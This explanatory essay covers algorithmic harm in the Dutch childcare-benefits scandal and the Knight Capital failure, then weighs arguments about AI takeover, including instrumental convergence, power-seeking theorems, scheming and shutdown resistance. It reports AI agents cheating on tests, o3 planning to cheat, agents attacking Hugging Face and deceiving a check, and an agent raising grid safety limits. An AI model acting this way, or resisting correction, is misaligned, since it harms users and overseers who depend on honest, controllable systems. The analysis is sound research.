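From 2013 the office used a risk model to choose which claims to check. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a report by a committee of inquiry of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, gives the fullest history of the model. In April 2013, a television programme had exposed benefit fraud involving people from Bulgaria. Under political pressure, the office finished the model, tested it and put it into use over one long weekend. Nobody had checked statistically whether its indicators were relevant.

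*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority, describes how the model worked. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. It compared each new claim with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Each month, the 100 highest-scoring claims went to staff for a manual check, but staff could not see which indicators had raised a score.

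One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the applicant's score, but not enough to produce a high score alone. Records show the office used this indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, though the tax authority says its use began in 2013. The office dropped it because it no longer helped predict errors. The model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whether or not they had a second nationality.

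The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged the indicator discriminatory. People without Dutch nationality can claim the benefit if they live in the country legally, and the model had no indicator for legal residence. In 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data.

Poorer parents also came under more scrutiny. In the top group of a related selection method that the office used alongside the model, 82% of households had an income below €20,000 and 21% of applicants did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 7% and 4.5% among other claims. In a letter quoted by the Tweede Kamer, the government attributed part of the pattern to the fact that people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but said that bias could not be ruled out. The office also repeatedly rechecked people it had checked before, a feedback loop like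 the one in predictive policing.

### What the model did and what the law did

A high score could delay a payment and usually led to a request for documents. A staff member then decided the claim. The delays and document requests were burdens, but they do not explain how families came to owe more than they could ever repay. Michiel van Nispen, who chaired the inquiry, spoke of letters demanding €125,000 at short notice, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

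The law and the way officials applied it produced debts of that size. The inquiry found that laws made parents responsible for the accuracy of complicated information, required the office to reclaim money, and did not clearly distinguish mistakes from fraud.

Suppose a benefits office pays two groups of 10,000 families, and 10% of each group have made a small mistake. The office checks 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so it finds 20 mistakes in the first and 100 in the second. If each family with a detected mistake has to repay a €200 overpayment, the first group loses €4,000 and the second loses €20,000. If each has to repay a whole benefit of €10,000, the groups lose €200,000 and €1 million. Checking the second group more often makes its losses five times as large as the first group's, and demanding the whole benefit back makes both groups' losses 50 times as large.

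Fraud investigators also used nationality separately from the model, so removing it from the model would not have ended its use in the office. In two cases they obtained the nationality data of every applicant with a particular nationality. Their investigations often focused on childcare providers, so a family could come under suspicion without a high risk score. In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of 230 families overnight because of supposed signs of fraud, and officials later admitted that only 27 of the cases involved any, as DutchNews.nl (2019) reported.

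Parents got little help from the institutions that should have corrected these decisions. According to the tax news site Nextens, an earlier parliamentary committee found that the highest administrative court had helped keep the harsh rules in place for years. In 2017, the national ombudsman warned Eric Wiebes, then state secretary for finance. A month later, Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence of unnecessary harm. In his speech presenting that committee's findings, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, Van Dam (2020) said that ministers and top officials had had several chances to prevent, reduce or repair the damage.

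No one can say how many families would have escaped harm without the model. The later inquiry could not reconstruct how it had worked because the ministry did not supply the model or its results. Most likely, the model helped determine which families were harmed, and law and administration determined how severe the harm was.

The scandal brought down the government in 2021. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

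### Could a larger catastrophe happen the same way?

Severe harm can evidently come from an ordinary flaw when the surrounding organisation gives it enough reach. One of Knight's eight servers had missed an update, and the Dutch model ranked claims much as its designers intended. Neither system had a goal of its own. Combining the conditions could cause worse harm. If most large brokers had used Knight's software with the same fault, they could all have failed on the same morning, leaving none able to steady the market.

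The Knight and Dutch cases are good evidence of how harm spreads and why people are slow to stop it, but they are not evidence that a system would resist being stopped. Knight's software did nothing to keep itself running. The trading went on for 45 minutes because staff did not understand the fault and had no clear instructions for when to disconnect. Dutch officials could have changed the model or the repayment rules at any time, but politics, budgets and courts delayed them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to showing resistance, since they looked for ways to deceive a check they treated as real, though the company still shut them out.

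There is also a large gap in scale. Knight's loss fell mostly on one firm. The harm to Dutch families was severe and often irreversible, but the country could still investigate what had happened and replace its government.

### Limiting the spread

A staged release exposes a small part of a system to a change first, to limit the damage a flaw can do before someone notices it. Knight installed its new code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the trading programme it was written for did not open until 1 August, so the stages could not show how the servers would handle the programme's orders. A staged release needs real work at each stage and someone to inspect the results. The SEC says even a simple double-check could have revealed that one server had not received the new code.

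Limits on automatic action can work even when nobody knows what is wrong. If Knight had compared the orders leaving its software with those coming in, it would have seen at once that it was sending millions of orders after receiving only 212. If its software had been unable to trade beyond the account's $2 million limit, trading would have stopped in about a second, assuming the positions grew at a steady rate. A tight limit will sometimes block legitimate trades, so a firm has to decide how much business it will give up for protection. It also needs a rule for when to disconnect a faulty system, because repairing one while it runs can make things worse, as Knight's staff found.

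A second model can catch the first model's mistakes only where it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of cases and a checker misses 10% of those errors. Then errors go undetected in 1% of all cases. If the checker makes many of the same mistakes as the model and misses 60% of its errors, that figure rises to 6%. When Kim and colleagues used language models to mark other models' answers, the markers accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. Developers should measure how often a checker misses the model's errors, rather than assume that a model from another company will make different mistakes.

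Using a variety of models also has drawbacks. A flaw in one shared model needs only one repair, and a single vendor's records allow audits that would be very hard across hundreds of separate employers. Those audits still need to examine individual positions, because overall figures can hide disparities. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants 90% as often as White applicants, and US guidelines call for scrutiny when that ratio is below 80%. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data fell below 80% for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

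Appeals can catch errors that tests miss if people learn why a decision went against them and can challenge it before it harms them. In the Dutch case, staff could not see the reasons for a score, so they could hardly explain them to parents. Better explanations would not have been enough, though, because the courts upheld the rules that made the debts so large. Rejected job applicants have a different problem, because each employer sees only its own decision. A vendor can see that the same person has failed with ten employers, and could let them retake the games or ask a recruiter to read the application.

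## How likely are these design choices to cause a catastrophe?

The argument for expecting failures far worse than the Knight Capital and Dutch ones is about systems that plan ahead and that nobody can stop. Nobody has a sound way to estimate that risk as a single number, but the argument rests on separate claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### The argument in four premises

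The best-known recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that both of them reviewed, makes a similar case. The argument needs four premises:

1. The objectives that AI systems learn will remain imperfect.
2. Very capable systems will find extreme ways to satisfy those objectives.
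3. Under most objectives, it helps to gain resources and avoid correction. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
4. People will fail to intervene in time.

Moderate disagreements about the four premises lead to very different conclusions. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66%. If each has a 30% chance, it is below 1%. This calculation leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people deliberately using AI to do harm.

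### Imperfect objectives in models that understand people

The claim that objectives stay imperfect has the most evidence. Health systems predicted cost instead of need, raters rewarded flattery, and coding agents learned to pass tests without doing the work. But Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that small faults can be harmless, as in a misaligned system that values green tea slightly too much. The argument for catastrophe holds only if the fault is so severe that the system would accept the permanent loss of human control to achieve its goals.

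The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the danger of a badly worded goal with a hypothetical superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it answered that it would not, because the aim was to save lives. He concludes that a model with a good grasp of morality is much less likely to take such a goal literally.

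That is somewhat reassuring about wording, but a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it does. OpenAI's o3 correctly described its cheating plan as going against the user's intention, yet it kept planning to cheat on the same task. MIRI argues more generally that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values.

MIRI also compares training with evolution, as Hubinger and colleagues did. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith replies that evolution could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. A language model, however, learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text before developers start to shape its behaviour, which he argues makes those concepts more likely to guide the model. He adds that people who treat each bad incident as evidence that alignment is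 hard should also count the many cases in which models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, still thinks it plausible that the motives of current systems are strange in ways that tests have not revealed. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about the consequences. They argue that a superintelligent system with strange motives would create a world that people would find almost worthless. He accepts this for a system that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but he doesn't think developers need to build one.

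### Do capable systems pursue a goal steadily?

An extreme solution usually takes many steps, so a system has to keep to its objective along the way. The "Hot Mess" experiments by Hägele and colleagues are the most direct test of whether models do this. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The main tasks were:

- GPQA and MMLU, two sets of multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge
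- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs faults in real software
- safety questions, such as how the model would respond to a plan to disconnect it

The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, using a new random seed each time. "Error-incoherence" is its term for the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a software repair has to pass ten tests. The agent's code passes eight of them in every run, always fails the ninth, and passes the tenth half the time. The ninth test adds 1 to the squared bias. The tenth adds 0.25 to the squared bias and 0.25 to the variance. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.25 / 1.5, or about 17%.

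Errors became less consistent with longer reasoning, but hard questions also tend to need more reasoning. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, the team split the answers to each question by length into two halves. The longer answers were much less consistent but about equally accurate, so question difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

Long reasoning may be a symptom of error-incoherence rather than its cause. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons for unusually long in runs where it has already gone wrong.

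Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest. In a more controlled test, the team trained small transformers of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it. Survey respondents also tended to rate more intelligent animals, humans, organisations and AI models as less coherent, though such ratings are subjective.

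In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged but left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent cannot use it to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues give a reason to expect accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal: very few of the possible ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising one fixed objective.

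The results weaken the case that AI systems pursue goals single-mindedly, at least for models released in 2025. But the measurements require tasks with known answers, and running a company or a power grid has none. They also provide little information about faulty objectives, which are the starting point of the argument for catastrophe.

Another problem is that the measure compares separate runs and ignores what happens within each one. Suppose an agent works honestly in seven runs out of ten and carries out a careful plan to cheat in the other three. If honest runs score 1 and cheating runs score 0, the mean squared error is 0.3, of which 0.21 is variance. The agent's error-incoherence is therefore 70%, even though its cheating was carefully planned.

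The attack on Hugging Face also doesn't look much like an accident, because it was a sustained pursuit of something nobody had asked for. And accidents can be large, as Knight Capital's was.

### Can a trained system have a rule it will not break?

Even a system that pursues a goal steadily might be safe if it refused certain actions whatever the gain. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that no system built by optimisation can do this. Training on human feedback has to combine accuracy, politeness, safety and every other aim into one number, because the method that adjusts the parameters needs a single quantity to improve. In her example, accuracy contributes 100 points to the reward, so the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. She argues that a norm is not binding if the system will trade it for a large enough gain.

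Sarma believes that no variant of these systems is itself responsive to norms. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only gives refusal a high score, and a clever prompt can make compliance score higher. A separate filter restrains the system from outside but doesn't change how the system itself responds to norms. She therefore wants people to treat these systems as instruments and to check every important output themselves.

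The argument seems to depend on confusing the training objective with what the trained model computes. The single score guides changes to the parameters during training, but a finished language model normally calculates probabilities for the next token without using the reward. Suppose a developer scores thousands of small programs that recommend drug doses and keeps the best. That program may contain the instruction "if the dose is above the limit, stop". The instruction only compares the dose with the limit, so higher patient satisfaction would not change the result, even though the developer used a single score to select the program.

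Sarma anticipates part of this objection, saying that even if a network represents a norm internally, the representation still becomes a score when the model produces its output. But a model could give a forbidden answer almost no probability in every situation it encounters, so assigning a probability to each possible next word doesn't mean the model will trade each value off against others.

Her argument is stronger against a system that actually maximises a score when it acts. Suppose the system loses 100 points for breaking a rule and can't gain more than 50 from anything else. It will never take an action that is certain to break the rule. But a 1% risk of breaking it lowers the expected score by only one point, so the system will accept that risk to gain two. This doesn't show that the system has no norms, since careful doctors also accept small risks of serious harm, but a designer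 who wants an absolute barrier won't get one from a penalty like this.

Experiments can test whether current models have rules they reliably follow, and the results so far are not encouraging. Coding agents obeyed an instruction not to cheat under some wordings and ignored it under others. This supports Sarma's advice to check important outputs, but not her claim of impossibility. That claim is hard to test because, by her own account, no outside observation could confirm that a system has the mechanism she requires.

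Carlsmith thinks that safety will depend largely on rules about actions. An agent with a rule against lying would refuse to lie now even if that led it to tell five lies later, because the rule applies to its next statement, not to the number of lies in the world. Similarly, an agent that follows instructions would let people switch it off, even though it could then follow no more instructions. But companies also want agents that pursue results persistently, and such an agent may find a harmful method that the rules don't cover.

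### Why many goals favour staying switched on

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One example is staying in operation, since a system can do little for its goal once people switch it off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and where each action leads. An objective gives every state a score, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible score over time.

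A hypothetical robot can stay in any of three rooms or let people switch it off for good. It maximises its average score over a very long period, so it goes to whichever of these four states has the highest score and stays there. Being off has the highest score in six of the 24 ways to assign four different scores to the states, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18, or 75%. With 99 rooms, the share is 99%.

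The theorems generalise this count. If one action leads to more options than another, and the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller, then at least as many rearrangements of any given scores favour the first action as favour the second. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of scoring the possible states make it best to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

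Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the best result an agent could get from a state, averaged over many objectives:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value − score of the present state)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. If scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, a robot that is permanently off has a power of 1/2. A robot that can stay in either of two rooms has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random scores.

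The original theorems cover only optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. This answers the objection that the theorems don't apply to real systems because those are rarely optimal.

A system that avoids shutdown would not necessarily take control from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking power would disempower anyone else. They also note that designers do not choose objectives at random.

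### What counting can show

Thorstad's most effective objection uses a slightly different world, in which 1,000 harmless sleeping states replace the robot's single "off" state. Once asleep, the robot can never return to the rooms. There are now 1,003 places to end up, and a sleeping state has the top score in 99.7% of arrangements. The same theorem therefore implies that most objectives favour going to sleep.

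A defender could reply that a sensible system would treat all the sleeping states as nearly the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means abandoning the counting method. If 1,000 states of sleep should count as one, the original result also depended on how someone chose to divide up the world. A robot also acts on the scores it has, so counting other possible scores is little help in predicting its behaviour unless training was likely to produce those scores.

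Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope raise a similar objection to a counting argument about scheming, another name for deceptive alignment. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals would give a model a reason to scheme than would make it honest. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never work, because far more rules fit the training data and fail on new cases than fit the data and generalise. Yet trained networks often generalise well.

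They are right that a count is not a probability. Training is more likely to produce some rules than others, and a forecast has to take that into account. But this objection only removes an argument for scheming. It doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. If training happened to make schemers likely, for instance because many simple goals lead to the same good behaviour, the counting argument's conclusion would be correct even though its reasoning was flawed.

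Both sides of the debate argue from how common certain goals or systems are among the possible ones. MIRI compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose, and infers that a superintelligent system would probably be very bad for people. Hägele and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from the rarity of optimisers among possible systems. Neither argument shows which systems developers will actually produce.

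### From a useful aim to a takeover

The case for instrumental convergence also has support besides counting arguments, since money helps with most plans and a system cannot finish a task while it is off. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but separates this from two stronger claims, that agents will pursue power and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He says he would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

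Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system with many strange preferences to have at least one that more resources could always satisfy a little further. Carlsmith replies that such a preference gives the system some reason to take over, but other motives may outweigh it. For example, if a system values a successful takeover at 10 points and a failed attempt at −50, an attempt has positive expected value only when its chance of success is above 83%. If the system also has an aversion of 15 points to the act itself, the expected value is negative even when success is certain.

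So the danger depends heavily on how easy a takeover would be. Tarsney (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because you often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, a ship gives more power than a farm to an agent with business overseas, but less to one that needs food. Instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, presumably because control over almost everything helps with almost any goal.

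This makes it important that developers can correct a system. MIRI argues that a capable system would resist any change to its goal, because the change would make the present goal harder to achieve. Carlsmith wants developers to build systems that accept correction and to limit what those systems can do if their motives turn out to be wrong. A system that monitors others for suspicious behaviour, for example, doesn't need long-term aims. He is hopeful about this approach for systems of intermediate ability, which could then help research safer successors. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down chances to gain power.

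### Would people intervene in time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". They expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Institutions would then have time to notice failures and respond. On this view, a system's abilities in a laboratory are a poor guide to the power it will have in the world.

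The failures described earlier suggest that an AI system's access matters more than its ability. But the slow responses at Knight Capital and in the Dutch benefits scandal make it harder to trust institutions to react quickly.

Slow adoption also doesn't protect against a system that escapes before anyone adopts it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, and they caused harm during a test. But Hugging Face shut them out within days, which fits the view that ordinary defences can contain such failures, at least at this level of ability.

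MIRI thinks that experience with weaker systems will not be enough to make stronger ones safe. Developers normally improve a product by letting it fail and fixing the fault, but they could not recover from a failure that ended human control. They also cannot learn what a system would do with a real chance to take over by watching it when it has no such chance. Emergent misalignment gives a modest example of this problem, in which some models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a cue from their training appeared.

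MIRI also expects superintelligent systems to be extremely fast. Scientists who thought 10,000 times faster than normal would do about 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow such systems down, since faster thinking does not speed up a chemical reaction, but expects them to find ways to need fewer experiments. If MIRI is right, institutions that adapt over decades will not help. However, the argument assumes abilities far beyond those of any system discussed so far, and nobody can yet measure how much experiments would delay such a system.

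### From an accident to a lasting catastrophe

A failure that people do not stop may still do far less harm than extinction. In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence that the harm would spread, that intervention would fail and that civilisation could not recover.

The coding agent that raised the safety limits on an electricity grid might cause a blackout. The blackout would become a disaster for a whole civilisation only if it damaged equipment in many countries, perhaps because they all used the same agent, and engineers could not restore power for a long time. Anyone arguing that the blackout could cause human extinction would also have to explain why nobody could survive and adapt, given that people live in widely scattered places and in very different conditions.

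Sienicki and Sienicki describe another route to catastrophe that needs no sudden disaster. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. Delegation would become a catastrophe once people had permanently lost both the right and the practical ability to reverse it, even if they remained alive and prosperous.

They suggest comparing the growth of AI systems' capabilities with the growth of people's ability to monitor and interrupt them. There is no agreed unit for measuring either, and a widening gap would not prove that control was already inadequate. Their analysis gives no probability of extinction, but it helps show where protection might work, since blocking a necessary step on one route to extinction closes that route, though not the others.

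### Can anyone test the claim?

Researchers cannot directly test whether AI would cause human extinction, so Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask in *Extinction Risks from AI* whether theory could replace such a test. They examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and note that it would threaten people only if such extreme optimisation were possible.

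They compare the problem with a dispute about whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If the objection is that the Moon will have moved, a model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle the matter, however precise it is. By the same reasoning, a model that could test the argument for extinction has to include the things the argument is about:

- "Human" and "harm" must be complicated arrangements within the model's world, not labels that the designer attaches to states.
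- The system must be able to take apart almost anything for resources.
- Extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The system must have some way round its restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself, disabling the barrier, or using a method its designers did not foresee.

The robot with three rooms meets almost none of the conditions. It has no people to harm and nothing to dismantle, and its "off" state is only a label chosen by its designer. The railway junction described earlier has a crash, but only as a label with a value of zero. These models cannot show what a powerful system would do in a world like ours, but they can show that an argument is valid or that a conclusion depends on a hidden assumption, as the sleeping robot example does.

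A model that met all the conditions might be too complicated to prove anything about. The alternative is to experiment on increasingly powerful systems, which could create the danger that the experiments are meant to assess. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to show whether the risk is real. If so, the lack of proof doesn't justify confidence that the risk is real or that it isn't.

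That conclusion applies more to the argument as a whole than to its parts. Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the argument into smaller questions. Researchers can measure how often agents cheat, whether training makes them attend more closely to their graders, and whether they resist shutdown in controlled tests. Each result could make one of the premises more or less plausible, though none would give a probability of extinction.

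### What the published estimates mean

Some experts give probabilities anyway. In MIRI's essay, first published in early 2025, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term. The essay also quotes two researchers outside MIRI. Jan Leike, who then helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, said in August 2023 that the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe from such systems was probably between 10% and 90%. In April 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the "existential threat" at more than 50%.

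These figures are estimates of different things. MIRI's depends on what governments do, Leike's concerns superintelligent systems, and Hinton's, as quoted, has no time limit. Each comes from one person or one small group, and MIRI selected all of them for an essay calling for a halt to superintelligence development. They show that some well-informed people take the danger very seriously, but not how common that view is among researchers. Leike's range is also wide enough to include both the view that a catastrophe is unlikely and the view that it is almost certain.
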